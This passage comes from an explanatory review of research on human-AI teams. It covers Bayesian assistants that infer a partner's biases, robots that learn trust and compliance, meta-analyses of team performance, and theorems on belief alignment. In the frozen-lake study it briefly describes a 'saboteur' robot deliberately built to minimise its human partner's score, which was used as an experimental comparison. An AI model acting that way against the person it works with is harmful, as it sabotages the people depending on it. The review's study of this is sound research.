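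Ten steps is fast for a machine that started with 1,200 candidate people, but a simulated person who never slips is easy to identify, because each response eliminates every candidate who would have responded differently. If each response eliminated half the remaining candidates, ten responses would reduce 1,200 to about one. If the person slipped in one response out of ten, each response would provide only about half as much information, so the machine would need roughly twice as many steps.

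Part of the naive machine's deficit comes from a penalty that the designer chose, on top of any food it failed to collect. The return is the machine's own and includes a penalty for each override, so five overrides cancel out one piece of food.

### When the machine is the one who is wrong

Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the person knew the true risks and the machine overestimated them. The person alone now did best. The naive machine did very badly because the person kept overriding it, and it incurred a penalty each time. The centaur soon learned which proposals the person would accept, and it performed about as well as the person alone and a machine that knew the person's type from the start.

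They conclude that the person "effectively teaches the machine to perform a better policy via overrides." I would put it more narrowly, since in this model an override changes only what the machine believes about the person, not its estimate of how often diagonal moves fail. The machine makes better proposals because the person would reject worse ones, and it loses 0.2 for each rejection. The result therefore depends on the person objecting readily. Someone with a $c_h$ of 0.5 would have let more of the machine's mistakes through, and the machine would have learned that it could keep making them.

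When both models were correct, the centaur, the person, and the machine that knew the person's type all performed about equally well, so having to learn about a partner who needed no help did little harm to performance.

### When the goal is unknown too

In both centaur experiments, the machine knew what counted as a good outcome. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) knows neither the person's reward function nor their biases. It also has no past choices to learn from, because the person has never solved this particular problem before. The assistant only gives advice, of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the person takes every action.

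The simulated person first picks an action $a$ of their own and then considers the advised action $a'$. They switch to it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\,(Q(a') - Q(a))}},$$

where $Q$ is the person's own, possibly biased, estimate and $w$ sets how reliably they choose the option they think is better. If $w$ is 2, the person takes advice that looks better by 1 about 88% of the time, and advice that looks worse by 1 about 12% of the time. So one surprising response never reduces a candidate's probability to zero, as it can under the strict override rule.

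One of the two test problems is planning a day trip from a choice of 100 sights. The assistant has to infer which of 20 topics interest the person and how much they mind paying for admission. Roughly half of the simulated people have an anchoring bias and will not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current itinerary. For these people, the assistant may have to suggest a nearby sight before suggesting a better one further away.

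De Peuter and Kaski ran the problem 75 times. From 18 interactions onwards, people with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than people planning alone, and than people whose assistant inferred their preferences and planned for them. An assistant that could also change the itinerary itself was ahead from eight interactions onwards, but the person can't stop that assistant when it makes a bad change.

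They also tested whether learning the bias helps, by comparing an assistant that inferred it with one that assumed nobody had the anchoring bias and another that assumed everybody did. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred the bias significantly outperformed both. The centaur experiments don't isolate this benefit, because the naive machine there ignored the person altogether.

The other problem is managing a stock of three products with uncertain demand. The simulated manager plans as if demand were a single number, which an optimist sets too high and a pessimist too low. Over 20 runs of 50 steps, the average rewards were:

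| Kind of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assistant acts, but can hand a decision back to the person | 163.1 |
| Assistant watches ten steps, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant takes over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

The standard errors are about 8 to 12. Advice closed nearly all of the gap between an unaided manager and an assistant that knew the goal perfectly, but it also took the most time from the person. For someone willing to make only a few decisions, the best option was an assistant that took over at once and relied on its prior.

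De Peuter and Kaski found that on the day trip, the advising assistant inferred people's preferences slightly better than the others did, but they consider the difference too small to explain its lead. They think it leads mainly because a person can ignore bad advice, whereas a bad change that an assistant makes itself goes straight into the plan. If so, being able to reject advice makes up for much of what the machine gets wrong about the person.

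### How much does knowing the type add?

*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar doubt. In this study, an AI and a simulated user searched together for the highest point of an unknown landscape. On each of 20 turns, the AI chose the horizontal coordinate, the user saw it and chose the vertical one, and both then learned the height at that point. The users differed in how much they revised their beliefs after new evidence and how willing they were to try unexplored places. The AI inferred both traits from the user's choices and planned ahead with a Bayes-adaptive version of Monte Carlo tree search.

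The score was the greatest height found, on a scale from 0 to 100. The planning AI averaged 73.5 to 79.3, depending on the type of user. A greedy AI, which ignored the user and picked the coordinate of the point it rated most worth trying, averaged 67.5 to 71.0. Individual results had a spread of more than 20 points around each average. When neither side had any initial knowledge of the landscape, the greedy AI scored slightly higher, 72.1 to 69.5. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues suggest that early planning doesn't work in that case because the AI's model of the landscape is too poor.

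Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also gave the planning AI the user's true traits and initial knowledge. Averaged over the seven combinations of initial knowledge they tested, this AI scored 76.3, compared with 76.6 for the AI that had to infer the traits and 69.3 for the greedy one. They take this as a sign that their AI eventually captures the essential characteristics of the user. But the exact type may hardly matter in this task, and most of the gain may come from planning around a reasonable model of the partner, even if it is inexact. The result fits both explanations. The planning took about a minute per action, which is too slow to use with a real person.

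### People who forget

In the studies described so far, the person's bias is a fixed feature of how they see the task. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead models people whose memory fades, so the error in their beliefs changes during the task. In the test, a simulated person finds an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and must remember it to choose the arm that matches. Someone who has forgotten the object may turn the wrong way even though they are acting sensibly on what they remember.

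An observer has to estimate both how quickly the person forgets and what they still remember. The paper's method uses two layers of particles. Each outer particle is a guess at the person's memory limit, and it has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at what someone with that limit would remember by now. When the person acts, the method gives more weight to the outer particles whose inner particles make that action likely.

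In simulations, the method recovered the true memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps. That is many more than the ten steps in Food Shelter, but the tasks are very different. Here the machine also only watches, so it can't choose a proposal that would tell two types apart. An assistant can use the estimate to learn when a hint about what the person saw is enough and when the person's memory is so poor that the assistant should tell them which way to go.

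### Learning how far to trust advice

In Food Shelter, the machine that was wrong could learn what its partner would tolerate, but it could not learn that its partner was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) study a machine that can use its partner's suggestions to correct its beliefs about the situation. The machine acts, and its partner, the "suggester", recommends an action at every step. The machine treats each suggestion as evidence about both the hidden state of the world and the suggester's reliability.

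Reliability is a single number $\rho$, and the suggester recommends an action with probability proportional to $e^{\rho Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with $\rho = 0$ recommends each a third of the time. With $\rho = 1$, the frequencies are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with $\rho = 5$ the suggester almost always recommends the best action. The machine's belief covers five types, with $\rho$ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10.

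Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this on Tag, in which the machine chases a moving opponent, and on a version of the rock-collecting problem RockSample:

| What the machine does with suggestions | Tag, $\rho = 1$ | Tag, $\rho = 5$ | RockSample, $\rho = 1$ | RockSample, $\rho = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Always follows them | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
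| Assumes that $\rho$ is 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns $\rho$ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Following a weak suggester was worse than having none, but a machine still got some benefit from the suggestions if it learned how weak the suggester was. In both tasks, this machine did about as well as one that knew $\rho$ from the start. In RockSample, a machine that overestimated a weak suggester by assuming a $\rho$ of 5 scored 15.0, well below the 21.6 it would have earned by ignoring the suggestions.

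### The test person comes from the machine's own list

In these experiments, the simulated person usually decides exactly as the machine assumes, so the machine only has to find the right settings. The passenger with a $k$ of 7.5 follows the same override rule that the car uses to interpret overrides. The joint-search users follow the equations in the AI's model of them, and the reliabilities of the suggesters in the table are already among the machine's five types. The tests are worth running because a method that failed them would have little chance with real people, but success shows only that the machine can find the right candidate when it is among those the machine considers.

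The 19 seeds in the centaur experiments vary the chance events and the planner's random choices, but the main Food Shelter result uses the same simulated person in every run. Its error bands therefore measure only how much luck affects the outcome with that person. More runs with the same person would not show how much the outcome differs between people.

De Peuter and Kaski come closest to testing an imperfect list of candidates. Their particles, each a candidate reward function, could not cover every possibility, so the person's true preferences could fall between them. Late in the episodes, all the methods they compared had become confident in a wrong answer, with low uncertainty but high error. The advising assistant still did well because the simulated person could reject its bad suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the assistant has a wrong model of how the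 person makes decisions, though they think it unlikely that anyone could build a perfect model of human decision-making.

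## What happened when such systems worked with real people?

A study with real participants tests the machine's assumptions about people as well as its planning. Two research groups have run such studies with robots that plan in a BA-POMDP. Both found that teams scored higher with a robot that modelled its partner than with a comparison robot. The reason is harder to determine because the robots differed in more than one way.

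### Shopping from a list the robot can't see

In the study by Lee and colleagues, a participant and a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, collected items from a table. Only the participant knew the shopping list and could not tell the robot what was on it. Each side knew its own abilities but not the other's. The experimenters fixed these abilities in advance:

| Item | Participant's success rate | Robot's success rate |
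|---|---|---|
| Yellow cup | 50% | 80% |
| Green cup | 100% | 100% |
| Sweets | 100% | 0% |
| Cleaning agent | 0% | 100% |

The yellow cups were harder because half of them were faulty, with marks that showed only under ultraviolet light. The robot and the participant each had six turns per round, and the robot went first. Every list had eight or nine items, so the participant could never fill one alone.

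One of the eight possible lists shows how much the robot had to work out. The list consisted of a yellow cup, a green cup, one packet of sweets and six bottles of cleaning agent. Only the robot could pick up the bottles, and it had exactly six turns, so it had to take a bottle on every turn to complete the list, starting before the participant had done anything.

A robot that misjudges its partner's abilities will also misjudge the list. Suppose a participant can't lift bottles, but the robot assumes they can. It starts with equal probabilities for two lists, one full of bottles and one without any, and assumes that someone with the first list would take a bottle on half their turns. After three turns without a bottle, it gives the first list a probability of 11%. A robot that accounts for the participant's limitation stays at 50% if their other choices fit both lists equally well.

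Lee and colleagues gave their robot a model called the TICC-POMDP, where TICC stands for trust, intent and capability calibration. Its hidden state contains the list, the counts for the participant's abilities, and a second set of counts for what the participant believes the robot can do. The robot assumes that the participant learns from the robot's successes and failures in the same way. The list changes every round, while both sets of counts carry over.

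The counts for the participant's beliefs make it possible to reward the robot for teaching. At every step it earns a bonus, on top of the reward for the shopping, equal to

$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i),$$

where the outcomes $i$ are success and failure, $p_i$ is the probability that the participant is assumed to give each outcome, and $q_i$ is the true probability. The sum is 1 if the two agree completely and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

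Suppose a participant's counts are (4,1), an invented example, so they expect the robot to succeed in picking up the sweets 80% of the time. The robot always fails, so the overlap is $\min(0.8, 0) + \min(0.2, 1) = 0.2$. To correct the belief, the robot can deliberately demonstrate its inability, which it did in the experiment by hovering over the sweets without grasping them. One demonstration changes the counts to (4,2) and raises the overlap to 0.33, and another raises it to 0.43. Each demonstration uses a turn in which the robot could have picked up something on the list. Lee and colleagues added the bonus because a participant who knows that the robot can't take the sweets can plan accordingly in every later round.

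The researchers recruited 28 people from their university, with an average age of about 23. Half worked with this robot for five rounds, each with a new list. The other half worked with a robot that used a standard POMCP planner. This second robot also inferred the list from the participant's choices, but it had no model of ability and no bonus for teaching.

Over the last three rounds, teams with the TICC robot earned significantly higher rewards ($p = 0.002$). The difference was about 1.4 standard deviations, assuming the two groups were still equal in size after Lee and colleagues excluded four people. The TICC teams were ahead in each of these rounds, but the difference was significant only in the fourth ($p = 0.009$), not in the third ($p = 0.12$) or fifth ($p = 0.10$).

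People who had worked with the TICC robot also reported more trust in it after the final round ($p = 0.037$). The groups did not differ significantly on the other three survey questions, which asked whether the robot trusted the participant, understood what they were capable of and could infer their intentions. Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they analysed the rewards. The same correction across the four survey questions would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the difference in trust would not be significant.

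The TICC robot's estimates of its partners' abilities became more accurate over the five rounds, and so did the participants' answers about what the robot could do. The participants' improvement is consistent with the teaching having worked, but they may have noticed without any teaching that the robot never picks up sweets. The standard robot kept no comparable estimates of ability. In simulation, where the researchers could track both robots' beliefs about the list, the TICC robot was better at identifying it.

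The exclusions also matter in a study this small. Lee and colleagues dropped the four people because, after the last round, they rated the robot as worse than themselves at picking up the bottle, although participants couldn't pick it up at all. This is a reasonable check for careless answers, but it also measures how well participants had learned what the robot could do, which the TICC robot was supposed to improve. Lee and colleagues don't report which robot the four had worked with.

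Both robots planned ahead and inferred the list, so the difference in rewards must come from the model of participants' abilities, the bonus for teaching, or both. Testing a robot with the model but without the bonus would have separated their effects. The study also provides little evidence about learning what is particular to one person, because the rules gave every participant the same abilities. A robot that started with the correct values for those abilities would have had nothing to learn about them.

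### A robot that can overrule a person on the ice

Natarajan and colleagues reversed the centaur's order of play. In their frozen-lake game, the person moves first, and the robot can then interrupt the move or take control and replace it. If the robot blocks a move, the person can try it again or accept a penalty to check the ice with a sensor that is always right.

In clear parts of the 8×8 map, the person is right 90% of the time about whether a neighbouring square is slippery, but in fog only 40% of the time. The robot is right 75% of the time everywhere. The score drops by one point for each step, two for each use of the sensor and ten for each fall into a hole, and rises by 30 for reaching the goal.

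Before testing a robot that learns, the researchers studied how 30 people reacted to different kinds of intervention. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay, 2023) first reported the study. Everyone played two rounds in each of five conditions. In one, the robot never intervened. In the other four, it interrupted or took control, with or without an explanation. It followed a fixed rule, intervening if the person's move led towards a hole or slippery square, based on the robot's information, or made the route much longer. If the person insisted on the move, the robot gave way. Because the rule was the same in all four conditions with intervention, differences between them came from the style of intervention.

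The condition had a clear effect on the score ($p < 0.001$) and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the scores' ranks. Teams scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it never intervened. Explanations made no significant difference to the score, but they did affect people's preferences. Most participants gave first place to the robot that interrupted and explained, and last place to the one that took control without explaining, despite the higher scores.

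Participants also differed a good deal in how well they played. On average they failed to finish 1.7 of their ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. One person finished none and was excluded from the analysis. The researchers later built simulated players, and those that scored most like the real participants followed their own best plan 70% of the time and otherwise moved at random.

### The robot that learned how compliant people were

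The learning robot used Bayes-POMCP, the planner that tracks only how likely a person is to go along with its interventions. In a pilot with six people, Natarajan and colleagues found that teams scored highest with this robot, but the group was so small that they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

The full evaluation had 28 new participants, but the analysis excluded two who had display problems and one who failed every round, leaving 25. Each person played two rounds with each of three robots. One was the learning robot. Another followed the fixed rule from the earlier study and always explained itself. The last used the same planner as the learning robot but tried to minimise the team's score.

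The choice of robot accounted for 74% of the variation in the ranking of the scores ($p < 0.001$), but much of this must come from the saboteur, which was designed to lose. The learning robot also did significantly better than the one with the fixed rule, which is the more relevant comparison. The effect size shows that the test treated all 150 rounds as independent, although each person played six of them. With differences this large, that is unlikely to change the conclusion, but it makes the $p$-value less reliable.

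The game was hard even with the better robots. Participants failed about 3.5 of their six rounds on average. Even if everyone had failed both rounds with the saboteur, they would still have failed an average of about 1.5 of the four rounds with a robot that was trying to help.

People also reported trusting the learning robot more than the rule-based one and being more willing to comply with it ($p < 0.001$ for both). Compliance was measured by a questionnaire, with statements such as being willing to improve one's decision after the robot's intervention, so the result doesn't show that people gave way more often during the game. According to the paper's main text, people also liked the learning robot significantly more, but the supplement reports no significant difference from the rule-based robot. When asked which robot they most wanted to work with, 17 of the 25 people chose the learning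 robot, five chose the rule-based one, and three didn't answer. The researchers caution that this comparison of preferences needs more data.

The learning robot had at least three advantages over the fixed rule. It searched up to 30 moves ahead instead of judging only the next one. It could choose between interrupting and taking control, depending on the situation. It also had a belief about the person. The experiment with real people doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, and neither does comparing the robot with the saboteur, which had all three. The saboteur's results show how badly a robot with this much control can damage a person's game when it has the wrong objective.

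The simulations suggest that looking ahead without a model of the person is not enough, and Bayes-POMCP's advantage there was largest with players of low skill. But no real participant played with the planner that lacked a model, as a comparison of the robots shows:

| Robot | Plans many moves ahead | What it infers about its partner | Tested with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, standard planner | Yes | The list | Yes |
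| Shopping, TICC | Yes | The list, abilities and beliefs about the robot | Yes |
| Frozen lake, fixed rule | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Frozen lake, planner without a model | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Frozen lake, Bayes-POMCP | Yes | Readiness to comply | Yes |

Neither programme included a comparison robot that plans ahead with a good model of people in general but learns nothing about its current partner. For the frozen lake, the researchers could have taken a typical rate of compliance from the 30-person study and kept it fixed. If that robot had done as well as Bayes-POMCP, learning about each person would have added little. With only two short rounds per person, learning had little time to help.

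### Do human-AI teams usually beat the better partner?

Both studies compared one robot with another. For someone deciding whether to form a team at all, it is more useful to compare the team with the person alone and the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured all three. They expressed the 370 results as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

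On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). Having the stronger partner work alone would therefore usually have given better results on the outcomes these experiments measured.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, working together improved on both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

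| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in a centaur. People overriding good advice could explain the losses with a stronger AI, and Çelikok and colleagues designed their model to address this problem. But people also accept bad advice, and we can't tell from an average which mistake caused more of the losses.

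Newer AI systems don't seem to have changed these results much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. They collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than the better partner alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure looks worse than the one from 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap. It also rests on only 171 effects, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some errors in the extracted data are likely.

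The two robot studies can't show whether their teams outperformed the better partner working alone, since neither tested the robot alone. In the 30-person study on the frozen lake, people did better with a robot's help than without it. The evaluation of the learning robot had no condition without help, and it limited sensor use to five times per round to make people rely on the robot, so its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. In the shopping task, the participant couldn't complete a list alone and the robot didn't know what was on it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis excludes such tasks, which one partner can do only with the other's help.

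How the partners divide the work may matter more than how the AI presents its advice. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive ($g = 0.22$) but far from significant. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better relative to both people alone ($p = 0.005$) and the better partner ($p = 0.031$). They treat this as a hypothesis to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

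If the pattern holds, it favours the kind of model that Lee and colleagues used. Dividing work sensibly requires knowing who can do what, and the partners in the shopping task had to learn this as they worked. People could learn it in the frozen lake task too, where the person saw better in the clear and the robot saw better in fog. A person who noticed this should accept the robot's interventions in fog and resist them elsewhere. Bayes-POMCP used a single estimate of compliance, so it couldn't represent such a person well, which may have lowered the team's score.

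The evidence on explanations is less consistent. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$). In the frozen lake task, people liked the explanations but scored no higher with them. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too simple for anyone to need them.

None of this directly tests whether teams do better when the machine learns about its human partner. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared results by type of task, AI and participant, among other features, but not by whether the AI adapted to the person it was working with. Their averages come mostly from systems that give advice, and a machine that could predict when its user would wrongly reject that advice might do better than those systems did.

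### Partners who adapt too

Both robots treated their partner as someone with fixed habits. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead prepare a robot for partners who adapt to it. They first train simulated people with a range of robots whose strategies never change, so these people learn to adapt to whichever robot they meet. They then train the robot with these simulated people.

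One study tested a robot in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks cooperate to prepare a dish. With eight simulated people it had not met before, the robot succeeded in 90% of short trials, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative method. The simulated people had learned to wait until they could tell which recipe their partner was making. The robot had learned to expect this and committed to a recipe first. Robots trained by the other methods kept switching between recipes when they met an adaptive partner.

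Real cooks might start on a recipe at once and expect the robot to follow. A robot that always commits first would then compete with them over which recipe to make. Biswas and colleagues list studies with real users as future work.

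## What if the person and the machine read the same evidence differently?

In both centaur experiments, the person and the machine could see the full state of the task, so they never disagreed about it. When part of the state is hidden, each acts on a belief about it. Çelikok and colleagues point out that these beliefs can differ even if both partners have seen the same actions and observations. One may trust an instrument more than the other does, expect the world to change in a different way, or forget an earlier reading. Partners who want the same thing can then disagree about what to do. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem* and explore it with an example and a theorem, but have not simulated it.

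### A rover with a doubtful sensor

Consider a version of RockSample, the rock-collecting task, in which the rover's readings are always right on top of a rock and get noisier with distance. Suppose the person and the machine disagree only about how quickly the noise grows, and the machine is correct. The machine plans to check all the rocks from the starting corner and visit only the good ones. The person thinks readings from that distance are nearly worthless, so they override the machine to drive the rover to every rock.

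With invented numbers, say the machine assumes that a distant reading is right 95% of the time and the person assumes 55%. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that a certain rock is good. Each "good" reading multiplies the machine's odds by 19 and the person's by only 11/9:

| "Good" readings in a row | Machine's belief | Person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.60 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.73 |
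| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 11 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |

The person needs eleven good readings in a row to pass 0.9. A wrong reading cancels a right one, so with a sensor that really is 95% accurate, it would take about twelve readings on average. Moving closer before measuring would not necessarily help, because the person distrusts any reading that the rover didn't take on top of the rock.

The machine can keep measuring until the person comes round, but each reading takes time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what it would cost to give in. Suppose a good rock is worth 10, each step or reading costs 0.1, and the person's $c_h$ is 0.4. The first reading of a rock is "bad". The machine now gives it a 5% chance of being good and wants to drive past, while the person gives it 45% and wants to go and look. If all further readings are also bad, the comparison for a nearby rock and a distant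 one is:

| | Near rock | Far rock |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the detour | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Person lets the rover skip the rock at a probability of | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| "Bad" readings needed in total | 11 | 6 |
| Cost of the remaining readings | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Machine's expected loss if it makes the detour | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The machine should give in to the person about the near rock and persuade them about the far one. A machine-optimistic person would allow all the extra readings, because they lose at most 0.1 on each and expect the machine to do as they wish afterwards.

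All of this assumes the machine is right about the sensor's accuracy. If the true accuracy were 55%, the machine would be far too confident after one reading, and the person's override would prevent mistakes.

### What brings two beliefs closer?

Çelikok and colleagues measure disagreement by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the machine's belief to the person's,

$$D = \sum_s b_m(s)\,\ln\frac{b_m(s)}{b_h(s)},$$

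which is zero when the two beliefs are identical. In the first table, $D$ starts at 0, rises to 0.41 after one reading and 0.49 after two, and is down to 0.10 after eleven. So the first readings push the partners apart, and only later ones bring them back together.

Beliefs can also converge without any evidence, because changes in the world make old disagreements irrelevant. The *minimal mixing rate* $\alpha$ measures this effect. The overlap between two states is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two transition probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap for any pair. If a person switches between attentive and distracted with a probability of 0.2, as in the earlier example, then $\alpha = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. In older work, Boyen and Koller proved that each step shrinks $D$ by at least the fraction $\alpha$, here to 60% of its previous value or less. If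 both partners know how often people's attention wanders, a disagreement about whether someone was attentive ten steps ago has little effect on what they believe now.

The quality of a rock never changes, so $\alpha$ is zero in RockSample and this guarantee is empty. A lemma in the 2022 paper covers deterministic dynamics, where an action takes each state to exactly one next state. If no two states lead to the same next state (the transition matrix has full rank), the action only relabels the states, in the same way for both partners, so $D$ stays exactly the same. Driving around therefore never resolves a disagreement about a rock. An action can do so only if it merges states. For example, crushing the rock would end the disagreement if good and bad rocks both ended up in the same crushed state. Even merging leaves $D$ unchanged if both partners assign the same relative odds to the merged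 states.

That leaves observations. The paper's Theorem 6.4 combines their effect with mixing, for partners who agree about the dynamics when the machine has the correct sensor model. If $D'$ is the divergence after the next observation, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[D'] \le (1-\alpha)D + 3\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon} - \left(\frac{\gamma D}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln(1/\mu)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the person's sensor model, the largest divergence between the true probabilities of the readings and the ones the person assumes. The constant $\mu$ is a floor under both beliefs, so neither partner rules anything out. The *value of observation* $\gamma$ measures how clearly a difference between beliefs shows up in the readings they predict. If $M$ is the matrix of observation probabilities, with a column for each state,

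$$\gamma = \inf_{\lVert x\rVert_1 = 1} \lVert Mx\rVert_1.$$

It is 1 when observations reveal the state completely. For one rock and a 95% accurate sensor it is 0.9.

The last term brings the beliefs closer together, while the middle term allows them to diverge. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that when the dynamics are deterministic, the machine can align the beliefs only by having more measurements taken, which may take too long to be practical.

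### Testing the bound

The paper gives no numerical example, so the checks that follow are new calculations from its formula.

If $D = 1$, $\mu = 0.01$, $\gamma = 1$ and there is no mixing, the last term is only about 0.024, so the theorem guarantees convergence only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00006. For a 95% accurate sensor, which has a slightly lower $\gamma$, the person would have to know the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the bound allows $D$ to rise from 1 to about 1.93. In the rover example, the beliefs eventually converge even though $\varepsilon$ is 0.41, far outside the guaranteed range, so alignment is still possible when the condition fails.

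The theorem doesn't apply to RockSample with several rocks, because it requires $\gamma$ to be positive. Two rocks have four combinations of good and bad, but a reading has only two outcomes. Whenever there are fewer possible observations than states, some shift in belief leaves every prediction unchanged, so $\gamma$ is zero. For example, moving probability from "both good" to "only the first good" does not change the predicted reading of the first rock. $\gamma$ stays at zero however many readings the rover takes, although Çelikok and colleagues write that it rises with more readings.

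The theorem also fails in a case it covers. Suppose the sensor is 55% accurate, and the machine knows this but the person believes it is 95% accurate. Both start with a belief of 0.5. After one reading, the machine is 0.55 sure of what it showed and the person is 0.95 sure, so $D$ rises from 0 to 0.69. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.69$, the theorem limits $D$ to at most 0.25 on average. The mistake comes from a borrowed result in the proof, which gives a minimum for how far the partners' predictions of the next reading must diverge. Here that minimum is 0.44, but both partners initially expect a "good" reading with probability 0.5, so their predictions are identical. The inequality probably needs the extra condition that the beliefs already differ by enough compared with the error in the sensor model.

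The lemma still holds, and so does the argument from the rover, which needs only Bayes' rule. But a designer can't use the theorem to work out how many readings a sceptical person will need. The theorem also leaves out costs and doesn't specify how closely beliefs must agree before the person accepts a proposal.

### Evidence the person already has

In RockSample, both partners see every reading. In other settings, a person often sees only the machine's conclusion and has to guess how much of the evidence behind it is new to them. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who wrongly treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, an error psychologists and economists call *correlation neglect*.

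One of their medical examples shows why independence matters. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83%. But if the AI bases its flag on the same test result as the doctor, so that the two always agree, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag. A doctor who ignores the correlation would believe it is 83%.

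To cover the cases in between, the model treats evidence as a pool of separate cues. The *overlap* $\omega$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty would be zero for someone who combined everything correctly, so advice could never hurt them.

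The same research group extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and added trust. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, represent each side's evidence by its log-odds, $\ell_h$ for the person and $\ell_m$ for the machine. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of

$$\ell_h + t\,\ell_m,$$

where $t$ is their trust in the AI. Advice can make this person less accurate if $\omega > 1 - t/2$. It does so when the AI's capability, which is proportional to its number of cues, is below

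$$\frac{t + 2\omega - 2}{t}$$

times the person's own. With full trust ($t = 1$) and an overlap of 0.9, the AI does harm until it has 80% of the person's capability. Above about 107%, the AI alone does better than the two together. The team beats both of its members only in the narrow band between. Halving the trust lowers the first threshold to 60%, so some distrust protects people from counting the same evidence twice.

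But the harm is small in this version of the model. By the same formulas, a person who is right 76% of the time alone would drop to 75.1% at worst with full trust and an overlap of 0.9. No amount of overlap could lower a fully trusting person's accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Double counting changes a yes-or-no answer only when it changes which answer the evidence appears to favour. Amin and colleagues penalise the squared error of an estimate, and under that measure a team with high overlap can do worse than either partner alone. The university's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), attributes that stronger result to the newer study, but in that study's theorem the team is never worse than both partners.

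### What people did with an AI's answers

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an existing online study. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and gave a final answer. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 people.

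| | Person and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both groups, people alone were right 61.2% of the time, and the AI's help raised this to 82.4%. The team with GPT-4o was still significantly worse than GPT-4o alone ($p = 0.002$), while the difference for Llama was not significant.

People gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 times the weight that would be rational under the model. In the rover example, evidence that should move someone from 0.5 to 0.95 would move them only to 0.70. This is a milder case of the person who doubts the sensor. Someone who weighs evidence this way would need three independent pieces of that strength to pass 0.9.

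The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they don show how aware people were of the overlap, because there was little to notice. Estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and only about 0.20 in mathematics, where it was highest. With trust as low as 0.285, the model predicts that advice does harm only when overlap is above 0.86. The study is therefore good evidence that people underuse advice, but it hardly tests the prediction that advice can hurt.

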